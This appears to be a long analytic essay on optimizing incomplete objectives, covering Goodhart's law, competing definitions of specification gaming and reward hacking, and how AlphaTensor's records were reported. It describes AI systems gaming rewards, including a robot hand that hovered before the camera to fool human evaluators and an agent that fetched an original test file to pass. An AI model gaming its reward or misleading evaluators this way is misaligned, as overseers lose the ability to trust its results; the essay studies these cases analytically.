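Suppose each candidate in a search has a score U and an unscored quality q, such as accuracy or speed. The designers value V, which depends on both, for example V = U + q, but the search selects only on U. Its effect on q depends on how U and q are related among the candidates it can reach.

In a *tie*, many candidates share the best score but differ in q. For example, AlphaTensor's schemes with 49 multiplications have stability factors ranging from 136 to 1,046. In a *trade-off*, a higher U comes with a lower q. In a *difference of scope*, U measures something that has no bearing on V. For example, FunSearch's record cap set in eight dimensions did not help anyone who only wanted a better bound on the capacity.

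### The best of 1,000 candidates

If U and q both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation r, a candidate with score U has an expected q of rU. The best of 1,000 random candidates scores about 3.24 on average, so its expected q is 3.24r.

| Number of candidates | Expected U of the best | Its expected q, r = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
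| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 | −1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0 | −2.43 |

The column for r = 0 describes ties, where the score carries no information about q. Searching harder neither lowers nor raises q, so the winner is as likely to be below average on q as above. With r = −0.5, the search lowers q by half a unit for every unit of U it gains. When the difference is one of scope, searching harder changes neither q nor V and only uses computing time.

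Here, the harm from a trade-off grows slowly as the search gets larger. For large N, the highest of N scores grows roughly as √(2 ln N), a standard result that *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses in its own model of optimizing a proxy. Making the search a thousand times larger therefore increases the gain in U, and the loss in q, by only about half.

V can rise even as q falls. If V = U + wq, each one-unit increase in U changes expected V by 1 + wr. With r = −0.5, expected V rises with U as long as w is less than 2. With w = 3, it falls to −1.62 for the best of 1,000 and −2.43 for the best of a million. In this model, optimization either helps throughout or harms throughout. It can help at first and harm later only if the trade-off between the qualities changes as U rises.

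### When qualities compete for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a score that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so not every combination of attributes is possible, and the amount of one attribute that must be given up to gain more of another can change.

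Their example is a system that recommends content. The person values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The system's score, which it tries to maximize, is revenue plus engagement. If it shifts resources evenly toward those two, the total rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The score is only 10 at that point, so the system keeps going. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops when revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the others are 0. The score and the total are then both about 14.1, which leaves the total lower than at the start.

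Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would give a higher score, so the original state could not have been the best.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every attribute uses up shared resources, so more of any attribute always costs more.
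- The cost and the score change continuously, which allows arbitrarily small exchanges.
- The score always rises when a mentioned attribute rises.
- The machine optimizes completely, getting as close as possible to the highest feasible score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a state with every unmentioned attribute at its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem shows that optimizing the score eventually takes true utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, for any level of true utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Second, an unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough.

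The philosopher Sven Neth thinks this condition is the wrong one. *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y, neither of which can be negative. Resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20, the true value is x + y, and the score is x alone. Optimization ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. The true value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point was (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it was (2, 2). The condition holds in both cases, but the lower bound on y prevents a loss in the second. The condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimizing a proxy can still do harm in such a world.

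Neth proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute left out of the score is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, a process that settles on the highest score must end in a worse state than it started from. The condition is easier to check in a particular case, because one only has to judge whether losing one quality completely would outweigh any gain in the score.

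### Which cases fit the theorem

The theorem's assumptions do not hold for the number of multiplications in a scheme. The count is a whole number, so it cannot be reduced slightly in exchange for a slight loss of accuracy, as the proof requires. If the theorem did apply, AlphaTensor's search should have ended with the least stable schemes that its small coefficients allow, but it found schemes with a wide range of stability factors.

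The entry-wise error guarantee is closer to what the theorem describes because, as Ballard and colleagues explain, no fast scheme can provide it. But a scheme either has this guarantee or lacks it, so it can't be traded away gradually.

The invented example from the start, minimizing the area under a nonnegative function, fits the theorem much better. Suppose the designer wants a wide bump but scores only its area, and requires a height of 1 at x = 0. A triangle that falls to zero at x = w has area w/2. If the score is s = −area, the possible pairs of score and width satisfy s + w/2 ≤ 0, which is the kind of resource limit the theorem requires. A width of 0.2 gives an area of 0.1, and 0.02 gives 0.01, so the search keeps narrowing the bump.

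Sorting routines fit the theorem only loosely. Neri's routine with a lookup table shows that program length can trade off against memory, but only in whole steps. The theorem does not cover differences of scope. For example, capacity is a property of the cap set problem rather than of any particular cap set, so a search over cap sets cannot change it.

### Goodhart's law when the score is exact

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

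*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for noise. If a measurement equals the goal plus random error, the candidate with the highest measurement probably also had an error in its favor. This applies to measured running times and Monte Carlo estimates of volume. An exact check removes the error, but the score can still be imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Even if height is measured exactly, the tallest person is not necessarily the best player.

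In the normal model with r = 0 and V = U + q, the best scorer of 1,000 has an expected V of 3.24, while the candidate with the highest V averages about 4.58. Ignoring q therefore lowers the selected candidate's expected V by 1.34, even though every score is correct. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of an earlier version of the classification, objects that the original law does not seem to be about regressional effects. That objection is reasonable for ties, because a higher U still predicts a higher V exactly as well as it did before.

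*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a proxy and its goal holds for ordinary candidates but fails for extreme ones, even without measurement error. In the recommendation example, raising revenue and engagement together increases the total until both reach 5 and then reduces it, although the score remains accurate. The relationship can also change because the candidates are of a different kind, as when program length stopped tracking running time for AlphaDev's routines with branches.

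In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between score and goal, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. Long tails make the harmful form more likely. The normal model has thin tails, so it is a mild case.

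*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the score breaks the connection that made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this "does not require any uncertainty". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.

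Translating mathematics into Lean has a similar problem. A translator who understands a statement tends to write code that both compiles and preserves its meaning. An agent that revises its code in response to error messages, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, can make the code compile without making it any more faithful to the statement.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Counting the dead cobras accurately would not have prevented this. AlphaTensor's search involved no such party, since the program optimized only its reward, but people who submit results to a competition or leaderboard have aims of their own.

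An exact check therefore rules out only the part of Goodhart's law that comes from errors in the score.

### Choosing among ties

Designers can resolve a tie by keeping all the top scorers and choosing the one with the highest q. If 100 candidates share the top score and their q values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest q among them is 2.51 on average, compared with 0 for a candidate picked at random. Choosing by q doesn't lower U, and q has to be measured for only 100 candidates. AlphaTensor's runtime reward, which applies only to correct schemes, has the same advantage.

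This works only if the search saves the schemes that tie for the best score. If it saves just one, there are no alternatives to choose from, although changing coordinates can sometimes recover some by generating equivalent schemes.

Programs that nearly tie for the best score are also worth checking, because comparing speed only among the shortest programs would have missed the 43-instruction sort that AlphaDev's developers chose for the C++ library.

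### Pricing a trade-off

Selecting for q after the search doesn't help much when q trades off against the score, because the candidates with the best scores mostly have low q. The designer has to include q in the search, either by setting a minimum for it or by adding it to the score with a weight. The table compares these options for 1,000 candidates with r = −0.5 and V = U + q.

| Rule for choosing | Expected U | Expected q | Expected V |
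|---|---|---|---|
| Highest U | 3.24 | −1.62 | 1.62 |
| Highest U among those with q ≥ 0 | 2.35 | 0.40 | 2.75 |
| Highest U + q | 1.62 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

Giving q a roughly correct weight is far better than leaving it out. Scoring U + q/2 or U + 2q, which gives q half or double its true weight, still yields an expected V of 2.81.

Searching less hard is a weaker remedy. A *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random from the top fraction of candidates. In this example, choosing from the top 10% gives an expected U of 1.75 and an expected q of −0.88, so the gain and the harm shrink in the same proportion. It is more useful to use a quantilizer when the harm grows faster than the gain, as in the later stages of the recommendation example.

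Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The machine can hold constant the attributes that the score leaves out, so that any gain in a suitable score is a real gain, or the person can keep changing the score. In their combined method, the person repeatedly picks the attributes where a unit of resources adds the most and the least value, and the machine may trade only between those two.

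In the recommendation example, the designer could first score revenue plus diversity, which start at 1 and 7, and freeze the other two attributes. The squares of revenue and diversity add up to 50, so their sum is highest when both are 5. Doing the same for engagement and well-being brings all four attributes to 5 and the total to 20, the highest possible.

Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and knowing how much each one matters. If designers could do that, they would have little need for a proxy. The objection is strong for community well-being but weaker for matrix multiplication, because a program can calculate a scheme's stability factor directly from its coefficients.

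### Changing the question

Adding a penalty to the score or a tie-break cannot fix a difference in scope between the score and the designer's goal, because no candidate in the search has what the designer wants. The designer has to search for a different kind of object, as the FunSearch team did when it looked for admissible sets to improve the lower bound on the cap set capacity.

It helps to work out in advance which value of U, if any, would change V, because the designer can then judge whether that value is achievable. For the capacity, it was 586 points in eight dimensions. When no value of U would change V, as when U is a kissing number in 11 dimensions and V is the growth rate over all dimensions, the designer can abandon the search or admit that the record itself is the goal.

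A score that counts only multiplications ranks two schemes with the same count as equal, even if one is more numerically stable. A scheme that saves operations gives up some of the guarantee on the error in each entry. For someone who wants a new bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications would differ in scope, because the score covers one matrix size and the exponent describes how the operation count grows with size. A project may have more than one of these problems and need a different remedy for each.

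### The limits of scoring several qualities

A multi-objective search can report the *Pareto frontier* instead of weighting the qualities in advance. The frontier is the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every listed quality. People can then see the trade-offs before they choose.

The frontier grows quickly with the number of qualities. If the qualities are independent, about 7 of 1,000 random candidates are on the frontier for two qualities, 29 for three and 157 for five. Choosing among the 157 still requires a view of how much each quality is worth.

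Optimizing a score can lead to bad outcomes even when the score includes every attribute that matters, if it weights them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that every point on the Pareto frontier maximizes some score that rises in every attribute. In their example, a restaurant's software uses a score that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the weights are so bad that maximizing the score sacrifices satisfaction completely.

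The size of the loss depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people value 2a + b and the score is a + 2b, where neither attribute can be negative. If the limit is a + b ≤ 1, maximizing the score gives a = 0 and b = 1, which is worth 1 to people out of a possible 2. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 1, they get 1.79 out of a possible 2.24. Errors in the weights caused little loss in the normal model because its frontier is similarly rounded. Cross and colleagues show that bad scores exist, but not how likely a designer is to choose one.

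Qualities that nobody has listed are harder to protect. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, every attribute left out of the score falls to its minimum, however many others are included. But a longer list can leave people better off overall. In the recommendation example, the final total is 10 if the score includes one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. The starting total is 16, so a score with three attributes improves on it even though the fourth attribute ends at zero.

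A quality left out of the score may be safe because it is independent of everything in the score, but nobody can check that for a quality they have not thought of. For example, few people would have listed the order in which std::sort leaves equal elements before Google's tests turned out to depend on it.

Neth suggests optimizing a proxy only until things get worse, then stopping to find a better one. This does not require a complete list of the qualities designers value, but someone has to notice the decline and work out its cause. LLVM's developers could withdraw the faster sort because users reported slowdowns within weeks. A rare numerical error in a library might go unnoticed for much longer.

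## Whether optimizing an incomplete objective is specification gaming

When a search raises its score but loses a quality that people wanted, critics often call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Some of these cases meet one published definition but not another, so whether the terms apply depends on the definition used.

### Four definitions

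*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. The definition doesn't require that anything gets worse, or that the agent knows what the designers wanted. Elsewhere, the post uses narrower wording, in which the agent exploits a loophole "at the expense of the intended outcome".

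*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "reward hacking" for an easy solution that "formally maximizes" the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". It distinguishes this from *negative side effects*, which occur when an objective covers one task and leaves out everything else. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess hacks its reward if it shuts its eyes, whereas knocking over a vase on the shortest path across the room is a side effect. An objective that counts only multiplications similarly leaves out rounding errors.

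The line between optimizing an incomplete objective and specification gaming is not sharp, because Amodei and colleagues also list Goodhart's law as a source of reward hacking. Their example is a robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses. A robot that cleans more normally uses more bleach, but it can also earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions instead of judging a single result. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected total rewards of policy π under the two functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

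J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers what people wanted.

An omission does not always make a proxy hackable with respect to the true objective. Suppose cleaning each of three rooms is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. Skipping a counted room lowers the proxy score by 1, and cleaning the kitchen adds only 1 to the true value, so an outcome with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a higher-scoring outcome can be worth less. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 but is worth 2.

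Allowing random policies makes the condition much harder to meet. A robot that cleans the attic and kitchen nine times out of ten, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected score of 0.9 under the two-room proxy and a true value of 1.8. Cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the true value to 1, so even this proxy is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all random policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank the policies identically or one of them is constant.

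Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this too restrictive, since almost no realistic proxy could pass. They start from a *base policy* π₀, such as ordinary human driving. A function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward R over the situations and actions that occur under π₀. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for that proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

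J(π, R) < J(π₀, R).

In their traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. The optimized self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move faster but left everyone else waiting. The median true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. A mediocre policy would not have counted as hacking if its true reward had at least matched the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the 2022 one.

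### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use different definitions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) requires only that the proxy reward far exceeds the true reward for some action in some situation. This makes sense only if both rewards use the same units. A count of 48 multiplications, for example, can't be compared with a running time. Adding 1,000 to every proxy reward in a task that never ends would also meet the definition, even though it wouldn't change which policy is best.

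*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the 2022 definition to training in which a program accepts or rejects a model's answers. Suppose that the program accepts 50% of all answers early in training, 40% being correct and 10% wrong. Later it accepts 75%, with 45% correct and 30% wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong has doubled from 20% to 40%, but this is not reward hacking in the 2022 sense because correct answers also rose. It would have been reward hacking if correct answers had fallen to 35%.

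Other papers require that the agent exploit a flaw. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates reward hacking from an *unearned pass*, in which a weak verifier accepts a bad solution but there is no evidence that the agent targeted the weakness. In one case counted as hacking, the agent fetched the original version of the exact test file from a public site. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also requires that a model exploit flaws, but it studies models in use rather than in training.

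A third approach defines reward hacking by what the designers want. In *MONA* (2025), it means getting a high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Krakovna, 2026) defines it as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The paper divides reward hacking into cases with a flawed reward and cases with a badly constrained environment, and accepts that the two overlap.

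*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six kinds of reward hacking, including "specification gaming" and "proxy optimization" as separate kinds. Optimizing an incomplete objective would probably count as proxy optimization in most cases. But the paper also uses "specification gaming" to mean reward hacking as a whole, so the distinction is not very firm.

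### The argument that these cases are gaming

The case for calling them gaming has three premises:

1. The result met the score.
2. The score stood for something else that the designers wanted.
3. The result did not deliver that other thing.

If all three premises are true, the result fits the 2020 definition. An exact check proves that the result met the score, so the dispute is about the other two.

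The argument risks counting ordinary disappointments as gaming. A student can learn a whole course, earn full marks and forget everything within a year. The marks were meant to reflect lasting knowledge, which the student didn't gain, but nobody would say that the student gamed the exam. OpenAI notes in *faulty reward functions*, its post about the CoastRunners boat, that easily measured proxies often work well. To distinguish gaming from ordinary disappointment, the argument needs the narrower wording from 2020, in which the score comes at the expense of the outcome.

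It is unclear whether the multiplication count was a proxy for anything else. A mathematician who studies tensor rank wants the count itself, but Fawzi and colleagues wrote that they were focusing on practical algorithms, so speed was at least part of their aim. The argument looks strongest for AlphaEvolve's complex-valued scheme with 48 multiplications. Applied once to large real matrices, the scheme can need more real block products than the usual method, so all three premises hold for someone who wanted speed.

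AlphaDev's latency statistic was clearly a proxy for faster programs, but it is less clear whether optimizing it produced them. The AlphaDev routines in the C++ library made sorting much faster on tiny arrays but barely faster on large ones. This was a partial success, and the argument allows only for complete success or failure.

FunSearch's 512-point cap set in eight dimensions did not improve the bound on the cap set capacity. But FunSearch's developers ran a separate search for a better bound, so it is hard to argue that the size of the eight-dimensional cap set was a proxy for it.

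The argument is strongest when a theorem is misstated. A proof that a "perfect cuboid" exists because one edge may have length 0 satisfies the formal statement, but the intended question, about real boxes, is still open. Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers to Erdős problems are similar. Problem 124 is a weaker example because Erdős did ask the easier question in print.

Each row of the table specifies what people wanted and shows the result of applying each of the four older definitions. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, "yes" means that the score and the wanted outcome form a hackable pair.

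| Result | Wanted outcome | Krakovna and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 multiplications | Lowest known count | No | No | No | No |
| 48 complex multiplications, applied once | Speed on large real matrices | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if the count tracked speed before |
| Low fifth-percentile latency | Faster programs | Mostly no | No | Yes | Mostly no |
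| 512 points in eight dimensions | Better bound on the capacity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proof that allows an edge of length 0 | Answer about real boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The latency score is hackable because a routine can have a better fifth percentile than a steadier one but a worse average. There is no evidence that AlphaDev's routines got their scores this way.

The cap set score is unhackable with respect to the best known bound on the capacity, because a larger set never weakens that bound. The score does not qualify as a proxy under the 2024 definition, which requires correlation. Every eight-dimensional set with fewer than 586 points leaves the bound unchanged, so the score cannot correlate with it across those sets.

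The last "no" in the table is the hardest to accept because it excludes the clearest case of the five. If the baseline is an unsolved problem, a worthless proof leaves mathematicians no worse off, so it doesn't meet the 2024 definition. Laidlaw and colleagues designed that definition for controllers that replace an existing policy, and it fits a search for new objects less well.

### Objections

The term "specification gaming" seems to apply even when designers declare an omission, as Fawzi and colleagues did with numerical stability, although it seems odd to accuse the search of gaming them in that case. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) deliberately builds a gap between the reward and the true goal, to measure exactly how a remedy affects it, and calls the result specification gaming. That seems right as far as it goes,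 since the boat in CoastRunners would have circled the lagoon even if somebody had predicted it.

A declaration can still matter because it can establish what the search was for. If a team sets out to find the lowest count and leaves accuracy to later work, accuracy was not the intended outcome of that search, and the score was not a proxy for it. A remark about limitations matters less if the team also said it wanted practical algorithms.

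Another objection is that the result is still true and has its own worth. Truth alone isn't enough, since the boat really did hit all those targets and the proof about the flat box is valid. The objection succeeds when somebody wanted the scored property itself. People had tried to lower the multiplication count for 4×4 matrices for decades before AlphaTensor, whereas hardly anyone wants CoastRunners points for their own sake. The objection is weaker for misstated theorems. Proving one can usefully expose a badly worded problem, but nobody posed the problem for that reason.

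Given the distinction between hacking and side effects, one could object that AlphaTensor cannot have exploited the absence of rounding errors from its reward, because its search took no account of them. But if exploitation requires knowledge of the gap, most of the classic examples don't qualify as reward hacking either. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's real goal. Dharna and colleagues count this as reward hacking, even though they write that the agents did not know the behaviour was undesirable.

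The objection is stronger if it rests on where the points came from rather than on what anyone knew. In a StarCraft experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which could regrow their shields. The agents waited for the shields to regrow and attacked them again. The designers wanted the agents to finish off the enemy, and the agents scored more because they did not.

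An inaccurate scheme with 49 multiplications gains nothing from its inaccuracy, because an accurate scheme with 49 gets the same reward for its count. The objection therefore holds when comparing schemes with the same number of multiplications, but not for the entry-wise error guarantee, because any reduction in multiplications requires giving up that guarantee.

Finally, gaming, as most people use the word, doesn't require making anything worse than it was, so a new scheme can still be gaming even if people who dislike it can keep using the old one. The block-stacking arm left its designers no worse off than before training, when there was no stack either, yet Krakovna and colleagues use it as their first example of gaming by an artificial agent. The 2024 definition does require a loss, measured against its base policy. Such a loss is a good reason to worry about a deployed system, but most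 people would call some behavior gaming without it.

### A withdrawal test

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the complaint that a result didn't deserve its score with the complaint that it deserved its score but lacked something else people wanted. We can distinguish the two fairly well by asking whether the designers would withdraw the score if they saw the result and how it got that score.

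Optimizing an incomplete objective is close to the definition of specification gaming in *MONA*, but that definition depends on whether designers would want the behaviour. An engineer may agree that a scheme uses 48 multiplications and still not want it in a software library because it is slow.

A classic case from evolutionary search illustrates withdrawal. Researchers used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit that kept time. According to Amodei and colleagues, the circuit became a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Skalse and colleagues describe it as picking up signals from other machines' oscillators instead of having its own. The circuit scored well because the signal had the right rhythm. But it would presumably stop keeping time if someone switched off the computer, and a designer who had asked for an oscillator would probably remove it from the results.

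The designers would not discard a record-low multiplication count because the scheme turned out to be slow or inaccurate. They might lose interest in using the scheme, but it would still hold the record. When Fawzi and colleagues wanted speed, they added running time to the reward without dropping the multiplication count, and they still reported the schemes with the lowest counts as discoveries. This is only indirect evidence of how they would treat such a record, since nobody seems to have asked them.

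The scores for AlphaDev's latency result and the 512-point cap set would also remain valid, but the score for the proof about the flat box would not. Mathematicians would correct the statement and list the problem as unsolved again.

An incomplete objective can lead to gaming even when the check is exact, so the test does not simply reproduce the distinction between leaky checks and incomplete objectives. Gaming occurs in such cases when the objective omits something so central that the score becomes meaningless to the people who set it. In the experiment on ranking functions for singularities, the evaluator had no evident error, but the researchers did not accept the early candidates that merely tracked the number of steps.

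Some researchers already apply a version of this test through fixed rules. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a system that trains a model to write formal specifications for programs. A specification that guarantees only "true" is easy to verify but gives no information about the program. The system gives such specifications a reward of 0, because otherwise an empty one that passes could outscore a meaningful one that fails. It also gives 0 to any candidate that changes the program under test.

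*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often a stronger reference panel rejects credit given by the verifier used in training. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as verifier, the two rewards stayed close together, but the panel still rejected 15–21% of the newly credited criteria in medicine and 19–28% in science. The panel only stands in for the task's designers, whose judgments may differ.

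### Cases the test handles badly

Designers can disagree, or have two purposes at once. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for someone who uses games to compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent exploits a loophole, and an exploit may even be a good sign. That person would let the boat's score stand, while someone who wanted a boat that races would withdraw it. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games, so a single team could have had both reactions. In such cases, the test can at best produce a separate verdict for each purpose.

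Sometimes the person who posed a problem can no longer be asked what they meant. Erdős died in 1996, and the dispute over problem 124 is partly about whether he would have accepted the easy proof or corrected his wording. Although Bloom can decide what appears on his site, he cannot settle that question.

The question also assumes that designers can see what happened. In one experiment, human evaluators judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it, and the evaluators approved. They would have withdrawn their approval after seeing a second camera angle, so the test has to include how the result got its score. This may be impossible for a result that no person can follow, such as a very long and opaque program.

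Designers' aims can also change once they see a result. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which went against centuries of advice. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in an interview that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Those players might have rejected the move if asked at the time, but Go players now study it. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they know of no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

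*MONA* explains why Move 37 was safe to accept. The rules of Go specify the reward perfectly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When a reward may be misspecified, a strange strategy could be a discovery or an error, and the designers' first reaction is weak evidence of which it is.

Opinions can also shift the other way, as when a team that set out to find the lowest count learns that the winning scheme is slow and concludes that it had wanted speed all along. Designers can guard against this by writing down, before the run, what would make them withdraw a score. But if they could list every bad way to earn the reward, they would have written the reward to exclude them. In the block-stacking task, they would have had to think of requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face.

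## Whether the gaming has moved to the choice and reporting of objectives

A critic can grant that the search optimized its score legitimately and still argue that researchers gamed the choice of score and the reporting of the result. On this view, researchers pick a score they can do well on, then report a high score as the outcome everyone valued.

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers choose objectives under pressure to show results.
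2. The pressure leads them to favour objectives on which a search is likely to win.
3. They, or their readers, then give the result credit for more than the check established.

The first two premises are hard to test from outside, because few teams publish the objectives they considered and rejected. Fawzi and colleagues, who developed AlphaTensor, do give one reason for their choice. They call the discovery of matrix multiplication algorithms "particularly amenable to automation", because each algorithm corresponds to a way of decomposing a tensor. So they did consider whether a search could handle the problem. But a problem that suits a search can still be hard, and the team reported that AlphaTensor failed to beat 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, alongside its successes.

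According to *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better*, AlphaTensor is more impressive as a demonstration of AI than as an advance in mathematics. J. M. Landsberg of Texas A&M University, an outside mathematician, said this was the point, since DeepMind was trying to "show just how powerful AI is". DeepMind declined to discuss the work, so this is only his reading of its aims. If he is right, beating a famous record was a large part of what DeepMind wanted, and the number of multiplications was a good score for that purpose.

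The third premise is easier to test, because anyone can compare what the check established with what people wrote about it.

### The AlphaTensor paper and DeepMind's announcement

Fawzi and colleagues write that they focus on "practical" algorithms, by which they mean explicit low-rank decompositions, or schemes with few multiplications written out in full. In this sense, an algorithm is practical if somebody could program it, whether or not it would be fast. The word "faster" in the paper's title is ambiguous too. Complexity theorists often call an algorithm faster if it needs fewer operations, but most other readers will think of running time.

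*Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's announcement for general readers, shares five authors with the paper. It states that the number of steps in AlphaTensor's game captures an algorithm's efficiency, and that multiplications "matter much more than additions for overall efficiency". This is reasonable when the matrix entries are large blocks, but not when they are single numbers. It also fits poorly with the paper's own timing experiment, in which schemes with more additions than Strassen's ran faster.

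The announcement includes the most important qualifier, that the 4×4 record holds "in a finite field". But it doesn't explain that the record therefore doesn't apply to real numbers, which weather prediction and speech recognition, two of its examples of matrix multiplication, rely on. A general reader could easily conclude that the new scheme would speed up weather forecasts.

The announcement also credits AlphaTensor with rediscovering Strassen's algorithm without any knowledge of existing methods. AlphaTensor did find the seven products that way, but the researchers built in two of Strassen's other ideas, which were to look for such a combination and to apply it recursively to blocks.

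The claim about running time is more careful. The announcement gives a speed-up of 10–20% over "commonly used algorithms" and limits it to schemes tuned for particular hardware. In the team's own timings on a TPU, with matrices of size 8,192, a tuned scheme was 10.3% faster than the standard routine. Strassen's method applied twice was 6.6% faster than the standard routine, so the tuned scheme was about 3.5% faster than Strassen's (1.103/1.066). At size 20,480, a scheme tuned for size 16,384 was 15.8% faster than the standard routine and 6.8% faster than Strassen's. Both baselines are defensible, because the first comparison is useful to people who use the standard routine and the second measures how much AlphaTensor added to a method from 1969.

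The paper mentions numerical stability only near the end, as a metric it "did not consider" but that future work could optimize. The measurements appear only in the supplement, which Brown called "far more interesting than the paper" the day after publication. The disclosure was good enough for specialists, but few other readers would have seen it.

### Press coverage and two independent assessments

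The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* (2022) reports that AlphaTensor reduced 4×4 multiplication from 49 steps to 47, without saying that this works only modulo 2. It also says that the record for 5×5 matrices fell from 80 to 76, but those numbers are for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one. An update to the article corrects the 5×5 numbers to 98 before AlphaTensor, 96 with it, and 95 after Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved the result within days. The update doesn't say that the 96 and 95 also hold only modulo 2.

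Some of the exaggeration came from DeepMind rather than from journalists. The Decoder quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who co-wrote both the paper and the announcement, on the potential for gains of 10 to 20 percent "across trillions of calculations per day". The team had measured gains of this size only for large matrices on two kinds of chip.

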